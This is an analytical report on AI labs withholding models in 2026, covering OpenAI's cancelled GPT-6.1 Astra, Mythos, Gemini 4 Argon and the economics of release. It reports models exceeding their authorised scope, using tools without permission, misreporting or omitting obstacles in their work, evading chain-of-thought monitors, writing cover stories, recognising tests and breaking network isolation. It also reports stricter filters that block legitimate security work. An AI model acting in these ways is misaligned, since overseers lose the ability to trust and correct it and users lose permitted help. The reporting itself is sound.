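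The evidence on Astra's alignment was mixed. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from its internal use of Codex, its programming tool, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But the UK's AISI found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out simulated supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will install. Nobody had asked for these attacks, and their targets were outside the assigned task. According to The Next Web, Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, so the figures do not show how Astra behaved for customers. Both results can be true, since a model may behave well on everyday programming and badly when its job is to attack something.

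OpenAI also reported a weakness in its monitors, which read the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it acts). Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information there, and it sometimes evaded the monitors during certain sabotage tasks when testers told it to.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, 25 days after Astra's release, OpenAI said it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in ChatGPT and Codex in October. The Wall Street Journal reported the news first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and authorisation or on how it told users about the work it had done.

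Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes both faults in more detail. In tests, the model sometimes went ahead with a project without asking the user's permission and used outside tools when that was unsafe. It also failed at times to disclose accurately what it had or had not done. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that OpenAI called this deceptive behaviour. The term does not establish that the model meant to mislead anyone, since training that rewards reports for looking complete can also produce false ones.

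The two faults are worse together than either is alone. A user who knows that a model overstepped can undo the damage and set tighter limits, but the user may never find out if the model leaves it out of its report.

The model did worse than GPT-6 Astra on both points, according to Reporter.gr, a Greek news site that relayed the Journal's interview with Jain. OpenAI already sold Astra, so customers would have received an upgrade that was less trustworthy than the version they had. However, the new model was better at writing and at finishing demanding tasks without human help.

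Jain linked the faults to that improvement, describing a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", a model's tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. If a persistent model is updating a report and cannot open one of the files, it looks for another way in, where a lazy model would stop. The user wants that persistence if the file has merely moved, but not if someone has locked it on purpose. Training that rewards a model for getting past obstacles can also teach it to get past deliberate restrictions. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, a quality that customers pay for, so OpenAI could not train the persistence away without making the product worse.

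The decision came a few days after OpenAI disclosed that another model had reached the internet during training on 20 September. OpenAI said that model was not GPT-6.1 Astra, so the cancellation was based on test results rather than the incident.

Outside experts disagreed about how much credit OpenAI deserved. KBC, Kenya's public broadcaster, carried their reactions and called the decision a rare instance of a major developer pulling a release over safety. Tony Cohn of the Alan Turing Institute saw "a welcome sign" that the company took safety seriously. Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge thought the decision showed how much OpenAI still had to do to make its products safe. Both wanted independent checks. OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and announced the result. It publishes system cards for the models it deploys, but it never deployed GPT-6.1 Astra. Outsiders cannot tell how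 far the model fell short of the standard or whether another company would have released it.

OpenAI planned to reuse the base model, which is produced by the long first stage of training, where a model gets most of its knowledge. Companies shape a model's behavior mainly in later stages, so OpenAI could redo those without starting from scratch.

OpenAI did not hold back the rest of the 6.1 series either. It released GPT-6.1 Sol at its developer conference on 29 September, the day after the cancellation, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi*. Sol is a lighter model for everyday work, and it cost a fifth as much per token as GPT-6 Astra. On 26 October OpenAI published an *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for another model, GPT-6.1 Terra. The addendum includes alignment tests on respecting warnings and avoiding deceptive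 interactions with users, two areas close to the faults that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra.

Google shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro in 2026, but a cancellation alone does not show caution, since companies also drop models for ordinary reasons, such as disappointing results or a better successor close behind. GPT-6.1 Astra counts as a safety case because OpenAI named its faults and the model was otherwise good enough to have a launch date.

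### GPT-6.2

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation. It had meant to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, so customers got a new flagship 17 to 47 days later than planned. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) links the delay to OpenAI's wish for stronger safeguards.

Subscribers to the Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu plans could use both GPT-6.2 models from the first day, and programmers could use them through the API. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI priced GPT-6.2 Astra 20% below GPT-6 Astra and claimed higher scores on professional and scientific work at less than a third of the cost. A version for ordinary ChatGPT conversations followed on 23 November. It is based on Sol, according to Mynavi News' *ChatGPTに「GPT-6.2」が登場。画像理解やWeb検索、複雑な指示への追従性を強化* (2026), and is available only to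 paying users. GeekWeek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* notes that GPT-6 had reached all 1.2 billion ChatGPT users in October, and that OpenAI had given no date for GPT-6.2 on the free plan or the cheap Go plan.

OpenAI tightened the limits on the cybersecurity help that the public can get from its models. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) describes the tests behind that decision. OpenAI gave the models flaws in Chrome and its V8 engine that had become public between June and August. GPT-6.2 Astra managed to run code of its choosing in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship from eleven weeks earlier. Sol, the cheaper new model, reached 50.5%. In tests by Irregular, an outside security firm, GPT-6.2 Astra found and exploited unknown flaws in widely used systems, but no model broke into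 a fully protected target or solved any of the 15 hardest challenges.

OpenAI therefore tightened its default limits on risky security requests. It acknowledged that this would block some legitimate research and that the new models were less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work. At launch, it planned to reduce refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra only for Daybreak Red, a smaller group that it approves separately. Security engineers outside the programme therefore got less help from the new model, although it was more capable. Anthropic, by contrast, had loosened the filters on Fable with each update.

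OpenAI's results on misalignment are harder to reconcile with the September decision. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, quotes passages of the system card in which OpenAI reported that both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". Failure to report its work accurately was one of the two faults that had led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. The two models it did release had a related fault, which was again worse than in GPT-6 Astra. Infobae reported that the company was investigating the cause.

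The faults may differ in seriousness, since failing to mention an obstacle is milder than giving a false account of one's actions. OpenAI also found no general decline of the kind it had described in GPT-6.1 Astra on tasks that the models carried out on their own. It may have fixed the overstepping, reduced the misreporting and judged the remainder tolerable, or it may have applied a lower standard the second time. Outsiders cannot tell which without published scores for GPT-6.1 Astra, so the September cancellation is poor evidence of a fixed standard that later models must meet.

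### Gemini 4 Argon and Meta's Muse

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, two days after OpenAI's cancellation, but at first limited it to selected partners in a programme called Fairwind. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* describes them as cybersecurity partners that Google vets and bars from sharing their access, and notes that Google had given no date for a public release. Google gave a general explanation, reported in InfoCom's *Η Google παρουσιάζει το νέο μοντέλο αιχμής, το Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). It said that releasing frontier models safely was a top priority as they became more capable, so it would test with partners before a wider release. Thousands of Google employees were already using the model.

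The restriction lasted 13 days. On 13 October, Google opened Argon to developers and businesses that pay for its API and to subscribers on its Pro and Ultra plans, as Financial Express' *Google launches Gemini 4 Argon with focus on coding* (2026) reported. Google said it had tested the model for malicious use, misalignment and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* noted that free users still had no access. Since anyone can pay for access, Argon has been generally available since October.

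Argon is a delayed release, though the delay was very short. Companies had long let selected outsiders test models before launch. Google announced Argon at the start of such a test, which made an ordinary step look like a restriction. If Google had waited until 13 October to announce it, few people would list Argon among the year's withheld models.

Even less is known about Meta's case. In mid-September Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said the company had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. He mentioned the delay while playing down the need for an industry-wide slowdown, so it served as an example of a company acting on its own. "Safety and security" could refer to misuse, misalignment or both.

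### The year's cases side by side

The table lists the restricted models from the spring and the later cases. It leaves out GPT-5.6, which also began with a limited preview, because the main issue in that case is who controls access.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Stated reason | Who had access first | What the public received, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | Misuse for hacking | About 50 organisations | Fable 5, a filtered model of the same class, on 9 June |
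| GPT-5.4-Cyber | April | Misuse for hacking | Vetted users | No public version |
| GPT-Rosalind | April | Misuse of biology | Vetted users | No public version |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Misuse and misalignment | A limited set of organisations | The model with its strongest cyber functions restricted, from September, for paying users |
| A Muse model | By mid-September | "Safety and security" | Meta | Delayed, with the outcome unclear |
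| GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | Misalignment: exceeding its scope and misreporting its work | No customers | Not released; GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | Testing before wider release | Vetted partners | The model on 13 October, for paying users |
| GPT-6 Cyber | 5 November | Misuse for hacking | Vetted users | No public version |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | Misuse for hacking | Paying users | The model with stricter cyber limits, the same day |

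The practice was less uniform than the nine entries make it look. Three of the models were meant for specialists from the start. Among the general-purpose flagships, excluding the Muse model, the public's longest wait after an announcement was the 63 days before Fable 5. The wait for Argon was under two weeks. All the restrictions that lasted concern hacking or biology.

### From misuse to misalignment

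In April the companies said they feared the wrong person using the model. By 3 September OpenAI was citing both misuse and misalignment, and on 28 September it cancelled a model over misalignment alone. Specialised models changed too. OpenAI advertises GPT-6 Cyber as trained to find flaws "while staying within the scope that researchers set". A tester with permission to attack one company's network needs a model that will not attack other networks, and OpenAI cannot ensure that by checking the tester's credentials.

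Labs remained concerned about misuse. OpenAI's cyber limits were tighter in November than in September, and Anthropic still blocks most security work on its public model. Misalignment became an additional concern, though GPT-6.1 Astra is so far the only flagship cancelled because of it.

Misuse and misalignment call for different remedies. Filters like those on Fable 5 suit misuse because a dangerous request usually shows what the user wants. With misalignment, the request is harmless. For example, a user asks a model to fix a program, and the model, without being told to, uses a password that nobody gave it. Filtering requests and vetting users don't prevent this because neither the request nor the user is the source of the danger. A tiered release could even increase the danger, because approved experts get the version with the fewest restrictions.

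A developer can instead monitor the model and block actions that look unauthorised, as OpenAI does with Astra. It can also remove tools the model might misuse. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI resumed training its most capable systems only after cutting off their internet access. That is practical in a laboratory, but customers buy these models largely to have them browse, run programs and use other software. Monitoring lets customers keep those tools, but it catches only what the monitors recognise, and it may miss an inaccurate report that looks like any other.

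Fixing the fault itself takes further training, and until that works, a developer has to either withhold the model from everyone or release it with the fault. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra but released GPT-6.2, whose fault was less serious.

Deciding when the training has worked is also harder than testing for dangerous skills. A tester can count how often a model breaks into a browser, but measuring conduct requires the model to behave as it would in ordinary use. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being evaluated. Mowshowitz argued that alignment scores about equal to the previous model's therefore indicate lost ground, because the tests become more misleading as models improve, while people give the models harder tasks. His inference goes further than the data, since recognising a test does not prove that a model behaves worse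 outside it. Still, the recognition makes a good score weaker grounds for release than it used to be.

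## The case that a lasting change has begun

Soon after Anthropic limited Mythos Preview, some researchers predicted that other companies would do the same. Nature's May 2026 feature *Too dangerous to release* asked whether the model was the start of a "restricted-AI era". Helen Toner, interim head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former OpenAI board member, expected it to be "the first in a series rather than a one-off". Vasilios Mavroudis, who studies AI safety at the Alan Turing Institute, also thought other companies would adopt the strategy.

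People who hold this view argue that 2026 will not end as 2019 did, when OpenAI released GPT-2 in full after nine months, because the danger is now real. Nature noted that GPT-2 could do very little by today's standards, and The Decoder pointed to the thousands of software flaws that Anthropic could cite this time. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Nature that Mythos Preview seemed to be "a rapid acceleration of AI capabilities". But Nature also acknowledged that researchers without access to the model could not easily tell whether all of Anthropic's fears were justified.

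Toner thought the restrictions could outlast any one company's policy if governments decided that powerful AI is a dual-use technology, with military as well as civilian uses, and controlled it as they control defence equipment. The US government did something similar within weeks, when the Commerce Department put export restrictions on Mythos and Fable 5 on 12 June that cut off all access to the models. It lifted the restrictions on 30 June. According to Commerce Secretary Lutnick, Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on the release of future models as well. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, considers the first half of 2026 the start of "a new phase in AI governance".

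Toner was right that more restrictions would follow, but most of those on general-purpose models lasted only a short time. Nature asked Anthropic whether its goal of deploying Mythos-class models "at scale" included the public, and Anthropic did not answer. A few weeks later, it began selling Fable 5.

A bolder version of the argument holds that the public has lost access to the best models, probably for good. For more than three years after ChatGPT's release, anyone with a few dollars could use the best model of the day. On this view, that ended with Mythos Preview, and by the time the public gets models as strong, the companies will be withholding better ones. A competitor with a looser policy might restore access for a while, but the leading companies' policies are too similar for that to last.

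This argument makes the past sound more open than it was. Companies have always had better models in-house during the months between training and launch, so only a gap that never closes would be new. The months after June also fit the argument poorly, since most customers lacked only help with hacking and biology. In November, however, a news report suggested that a much wider gap was opening.

### What insiders told Axios

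On 24 November Axios published Mills's (2026) *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, which drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these models can be safely released. Axios ran the story under a stronger headline, "models too powerful to ever release", but some of the insiders think the problems are fixable. If they are right, the companies are delaying the models, however long the delay lasts.

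The sources described a debate over what to do with future models. One option is to reserve every new frontier model for internal use, in which case outsiders would see only what the company chose to publish.

A lab could also keep the model hidden and sell narrow products built on it, for business, science or mathematics. A customer might submit a mathematical problem and get back a proof, but couldn't use the model for anything else. Such a product would allow only a few uses, the reverse of Fable 5's approach, so it would limit most customers' access far more than the filters of 2026 have.

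Some insiders want the companies to stop training new models entirely. They have a reason to reject the other two options, since both leave a powerful model running inside the company. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports the researchers' warning that even internal testing and use carry risks. Anthropic's spokesperson made much the same point to Axios.

The companies have confirmed only part of this account.

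| Subject | What unnamed sources told Axios | What is on the record |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of unreleased models | Far beyond the public models | An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis; an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of proofs |
| Control | Difficult, if not impossible, in internal tests | An OpenAI research model broke out of its network isolation |
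| Hidden reasoning | The most advanced models conceal their reasoning or write a false "cover story" | OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra less likely than its predecessor to write down incriminating reasoning |
| An end to public release | Staff are debating it | Neither company has announced such a decision |
| Executives' priorities | Employees fear that profit will win over safety | OpenAI says new safety rules could slow releases; Anthropic says it may hold back even at a cost |

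The claim about control is the best documented of these. According to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026), OpenAI disclosed on 18 November that the breakout had led it to pause training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI resumed training after eleven days, which suggests that its leadership thought the problem was manageable.

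OpenAI's own figures also give some support to the claim about strength. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's scores on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Zvi Mowshowitz observed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the next internal model scored better than GPT-6.2, which OpenAI had released five days earlier. The scores confirm a gap, but a company that is always training its next model will have one, and they don't show how much more the internal model can do.

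The report is weakest on how many employees share these fears. Two dozen sources, some outside the companies, cannot show what most staff think, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. International Business Times' *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* noted that Axios named none of the employees and included no response from executives to the charge about profits. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, said the public deserved to hear from the employees directly. Direct testimony would let outsiders question the claims.

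### Whether dangerous abilities recur

The insiders' fears could explain why a company withholds its current models, but withholding will last only if the reasons for it also apply to future models. The argument that they will rests on four claims: dangerous abilities recur in every later model, safeguards improve more slowly than abilities, a company can profit from a model without selling access to it, and one company's restraint makes restraint easier for others.

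The year's record supports the claim that dangerous abilities recur in new models. Three days after Anthropic's announcement, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing a model that might match Mythos in cybersecurity. By September OpenAI had put GPT-6 Astra at its Critical level, and by November even its cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, beat Astra at exploiting flaws in Chrome. One would expect this if hacking draws on the programming and reasoning skills that customers pay for, because a developer cannot easily improve those skills without also improving hacking ability.

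New abilities can also appear without warning. Pachocki says OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematical problems for more than a year before the "groundbreaking results" began, with a model that had a log-perplexity of about 0.76. He expects further abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. If he is right, a company may not learn that a model is dangerous until training is finished.

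Mowshowitz doubted that better perplexity had caused the jump in mathematics, since many things about the models were improving at once. He also noted that OpenAI's perplexity scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, though later stages of training made the models far more useful. Perplexity is therefore a poor guide to when the next dangerous ability will arrive, and it could arrive without warning.

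The best objection is that labs can stop treating an ability as a reason to withhold models, even if later models still have it. OpenAI held back GPT-2 partly because it could write believable false news. Every later flagship model does that better, and companies sell them all. People got used to the risk or decided that the benefits outweighed it. The same could happen with hacking once defenders have fixed enough old software, though most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic has reported still have no known patch.

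Companies have found that they can sell a model with its hacking ability blocked, even while hacking remains dangerous. The recurrence of dangerous abilities is therefore a good reason to expect lasting limits on what the public may do with a model, but a weaker reason to expect companies to withhold whole models.

### Whether safeguards fall behind

That conclusion depends on the safeguards. If a company cannot reliably limit a model's dangerous behaviour, it cannot safely sell the model's other capabilities. Axios's sources described two ways safeguards fail as models improve.

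Both start with how companies train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a test scores each attempt, and training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores. This can teach a model to get around restrictions, as with GPT-6.1 Astra's persistence, and a more capable model finds more ways to do so.

Developers have tried to catch this by monitoring the chain of thought, which works only if the model writes down the reasoning it actually uses. The sources said that advanced models reach complex conclusions while writing down less of their reasoning, and that some write an innocent explanation to satisfy the people watching. A monitor may then miss cheating.

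Pachocki has said much the same in public. In a September essay quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". In November he warned that AI could help produce fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, according to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*. Capabilities could then advance faster than monitoring and safety.

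Restricting access by vetting users has weaknesses as well. By May, Nature was noting reports that people had gained unauthorised access to Mythos.

However, companies kept finding safeguards they considered good enough. Anthropic needed nine weeks to put filters on a Mythos-class model, and OpenAI needed 50 days to replace GPT-6.1 Astra with a model it was willing to sell. So far the waits are not getting longer, as they should be if safeguards were falling steadily behind.

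The companies decided for themselves what was good enough, though. A developer can make up for a crude misuse filter by blocking more, but filters do little about misalignment. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 with a reporting fault that it could not yet explain. The claim that safeguards lag is therefore more convincing for misalignment than for misuse.

The evidence doesn't show that the lag is permanent. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports that Pachocki wants to see more progress before developers go further, and that he named a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring as an example. Such a tool would weaken the case for withholding, but if researchers don't build one, withholding could last for years even if no one meant it to be permanent.

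### Whether a company can profit without selling access

Companies need money to keep training models, so they will withhold their best ones for long only if they can afford to. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked 25 researchers a version of this question in interviews of 40 to 60 minutes. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, seven months before Mythos Preview. Seven of the researchers worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

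The question was whether a company would release an AI system that could contribute meaningfully to building frontier models. Of the 20 researchers who answered clearly, 10 expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected companies to deploy them publicly, and six gave more qualified answers, such as that it would depend on the company. Field and colleagues also report that 17 of the 25 researchers expected models with advanced coding or research skills to be "increasingly reserved for internal use" at companies or governments. That is a looser prediction, since a company could reserve more for itself each year and still sell a good deal.

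The table gives the reasons and the number of interviews in which each came up.

| Reason | Favours | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Selling the model would help competitors | Internal use | 12 |
| Scarce computing power is worth more in the company's own research | Internal use | 10 |
| Outsiders could copy or misuse the model | Internal use | 6 |
| Companies need revenue and investors | Public release | 10 |
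| Governments would step in to prevent secrecy | Public release | 7 |
| Some companies' business or culture favours openness | Public release | 6 |
| Outside customers know uses that the company does not | Public release | 4 |
| The knowledge would spread anyway | Public release | 3 |

The most specific argument concerns computing power. A company has a limited number of chips, and it cannot run its own experiments on those it is using to serve customers. One former employee of a frontier company suggested that $100,000 of computing might do work that would cost $1 million in researchers' salaries. If that is right, a company could lose money by renting the model out at ordinary prices. Another participant expected companies to train a large model, never release it, and sell cheaper models distilled from it.

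The forecasts were made before the events, so the publicity around Mythos Preview cannot have influenced them. But they are the opinions of a small group, and "half" here means ten people. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, found ten of the 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations, and used Claude to sort the answers into categories. They did not claim a consensus among AI researchers.

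Most of the reasons participants gave for internal use are commercial. Even the six interviews about copying and misuse include a commercial fear, that a rival will distil the model. If the researchers who expected internal use are right, companies would withhold their best research models even if those models were perfectly safe. That would be a lasting change in who gets the strongest AI, and better safeguards would not reverse it.

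So far, the companies' actions have been closer to the qualified answers. Anthropic, for example, sells Fable 5 to everyone but filters some requests for help with building frontier models.

The main reason to doubt that internal use will pay is that labs need revenue. A startup founder in the study thought researchers underrated this pressure, since labs "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and must show investors growing revenue. The law firm CMS also warns, in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, that shareholder pressure and fierce competition may make it hard for companies to exercise their discretion over releases. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down, but according to Mowshowitz, the company wrote in its filing for the share sale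 that this call "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

Narrow products might resolve the conflict if customers paid enough for them. No leading company has yet tried to support itself with such products without also selling general access to a flagship model, so the claim that withheld models can earn enough to cover their costs is still a prediction.

### Whether restraint spreads

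A company that withholds a model risks losing customers to competitors. It loses less if competitors withhold theirs too, because customers can't get a better model elsewhere. A company that holds back also sets an example that others can follow at lower risk. In his September essay, Pachocki said he expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards.

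OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.4-Cyber, a week after the Mythos Preview announcement, is a doubtful case of one company following another. Fortune reported on 10 April that OpenAI was already working on a cybersecurity system for a small group of partners, so the two companies may have reached the same conclusion separately. A clearer example came in November, when Pachocki published OpenAI's perplexity scores and proposed common limits on training. Microsoft soon released a comparable score for its own model, MAI-2 Base, and supported the initiative. But Microsoft copied a disclosure, which costs a company much less than keeping a product off the market.

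Restraint can also make release more tempting, because when every other company is holding back, the one that releases gets the customers who want the best model. Some researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed thought no developer could afford to withhold abilities while competitors sold theirs. An agreement might remove that temptation, but International Business Times, citing Reuters, noted that Pachocki's proposal does not specify what milestone developers must reach, how anyone would measure it or who would check.

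Other organisations also copied OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 in 2019, but the practice faded once companies began selling access. In 2026 companies have mainly copied the less demanding forms of restraint, such as giving vetted partners early access and filtering hacking requests. By early December no competitor had followed OpenAI in cancelling a flagship model over misalignment.

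## The case that withholding only delays release

Withholding a model may matter less than it seems if companies only ever intend it to be temporary. A developer that withholds a model gives a reason, such as missing safeguards, and that reason can stop applying. Once engineers finish the safeguards or a competitor starts selling something similar, the developer gains little by waiting longer. People who hold this view expect nearly every withheld model to reach the public, either under its own name or as a closely related model.

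Those who think withholding only delays release can cite Anthropic's conduct. The company said in April that it wanted to release Mythos-class models once it had safeguards, and it released Fable 5 after 63 days. The Decoder had noted in April that the industry gave up withholding models after GPT-2, but thought safeguards alone were apparently no longer enough for a model like Mythos Preview. Fable 5 was such a model, and Anthropic sold it to everyone with filters in place.

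Other commentators stress competition. The Tech Trenches blog post *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* recounts that in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if its models outran its ability to keep them safe. Investors then valued the company at around $4 billion. In February 2026, when it was worth far more, Anthropic replaced the promise with published goals on which it grades itself. Wang and Soni (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* that some analysts and experts made the broader argument that no leading lab would slow down if that risked giving rivals an advantage.

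The broken pledge is weaker evidence than it seems, because Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview within two months of dropping the pledge, when none of its own rules required it to. But Anthropic's restraint now depends on its judgement at the time, which makes that restraint easier to end.

The timing of a release offers some evidence of whether safeguards or competition ended the delay. For GPT-2 it was more likely competition, since a similar model had been public for about ten weeks. Mythos Preview is less clear. Anthropic expected competitors to need 6 to 12 months to match the model's hacking skills, yet it released Fable 5 after two months. Finished safeguards can't be the whole explanation either, because a week before that release Anthropic had written that nobody had good enough safeguards. But a competitor can apply pressure without matching the withheld skill. Customers who could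 not get Anthropic's best model could buy OpenAI's new flagship, GPT-5.5, from 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, according to the model list of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress.

### The commercial pressure to release

Anthropic's finances became public in autumn 2026 because it was preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time. Its customers mostly pay according to how much they use its models. Anthropic's prospectus for investors called this "pay-for-intelligence" and said the company expected it to bring in most of its revenue for the foreseeable future, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Under this arrangement, a model earns nothing directly until customers can use it.

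Those customers adopt new models quickly. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reported that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old. This doesn't mean that Anthropic would lose 80% of its revenue by releasing nothing for six months, since many customers would keep using the older models. But people who switch so readily to a new Claude could also switch to another company's model. Yeni Şafak also noted that none of the paid models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had led the market for long. If a model is the best on sale for only a few months, a two-month delay uses up much of its most profitable period.

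Anthropic has to pay for computing whether or not it releases a model. In the first half of 2026 it spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure, or 55% of its revenue of $16.3 billion, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. It has promised to spend far more. Yeni Şafak reported that Anthropic owes at least $417 billion for chips and servers regardless of business conditions. The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* put all its contractual obligations at $895.4 billion, citing an amended filing of 2 November. Estimates differ mainly because some leave out contracts that are conditional or that Anthropic could still cancel. At the third quarter's rate of $16.8 billion in quarterly revenue, the lower figure equals about six years of sales and the higher one more than thirteen. Anthropic therefore needs its sales to keep growing.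 NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reported that the company warned investors that slower growth could strain its cash and raise the risk of default.

On 19 November Anthropic became the first of the leading model developers to list its shares, selling 980 million at $83 each to raise a record $81.3 billion. The shares closed that day at $97.17, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. Investors who pay that much expect years of further growth. Anthropic may also borrow. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reported that Amodei told CNBC he hoped for an investment-grade credit rating, and lenders who consider such ratings will want steady income.

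However, the same accounts show that a company can afford a short delay. Anthropic's revenue grew 145% from the first quarter to the second, although it withheld Mythos Preview from the public for 63 of the second quarter's 91 days. It still had Opus models to sell. Growth fell to 45% in the third quarter, after Fable 5 had gone on sale. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz attributed much of the slowdown to how Anthropic's models compared with others, including an impressive GPT-6 Astra. A developer can apparently withhold its best model without losing much revenue while its second-best still competes, but the pressure to release grows when the second-best falls behind.

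The new shareholders also cannot simply vote for faster releases, because a single special share gives Anthropic's founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company, as a public benefit corporation, must balance investors' financial interests against its stated purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. By Mowshowitz's count, the company had $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. These conditions allow the founders to delay releases but do not require them to.

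### What Anthropic told investors about holding models back

In the draft prospectus that Reuters reviewed in September, Anthropic wrote that new models drive customers' use of its products and therefore its revenue. It called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development", Wang and Soni reported. By this account, Anthropic can hold back one model for a while, but a long gap between releases would threaten its income.

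Anthropic also warned investors that its safety work "could slow our capability gains" compared with companies that accept no such limits, according to Yeni Şafak. NDTV Profit reported that Anthropic described deciding when a model is ready for the public as a matter of judgement, and said it might fail to recognise abilities that need restricting. It may also find a dangerous ability only after launch, and then have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense", as quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings are poor evidence of what Anthropic will do. But Anthropic did tell investors in advance that it might delay a sale for safety reasons.

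Amodei went further on the day of the listing, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He said Anthropic would pace both training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", and would not bend to business or political pressure. If Anthropic keeps its word, it will delay models until it is confident they are safe, but Amodei did not say that any model should stay private for good.

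He had earlier called for a slowdown, on 12 September, but Anthropic still released Opus 5.5 ten days later. Anthropic explained that it wanted to slow the development of future models that could fully automate AI research, for which it considers today's safety measures inadequate, according to *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, an article on the Swedish business site Dagens PS. The release was consistent with that distinction, but the distinction leaves open what Anthropic would do with a model that can automate its research. GPT-2 and Mythos Preview are weak precedents for that case, because their developers had no comparable reason to keep either model for themselves.

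### How every model can come out while the public stays behind

People who see a lasting change and people who see only delays can both be right. Suppose a company improves its models at a steady pace and releases every one after the same delay. The public eventually gets every model, but is always behind the company by the length of that delay.

The internal-public gap is the difference in capability between the best model a company uses itself and the best it offers to everyone. If withholding only delays release, the gap equals the pace of progress multiplied by the delay. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests, has been rising by about 14 points a year. At that pace, a delay of 63 days, as with Fable 5, means a gap of 14 × 63/365, or about 2.4 points. A delay of 264 days, as with GPT-2, means a gap of about 10 points.

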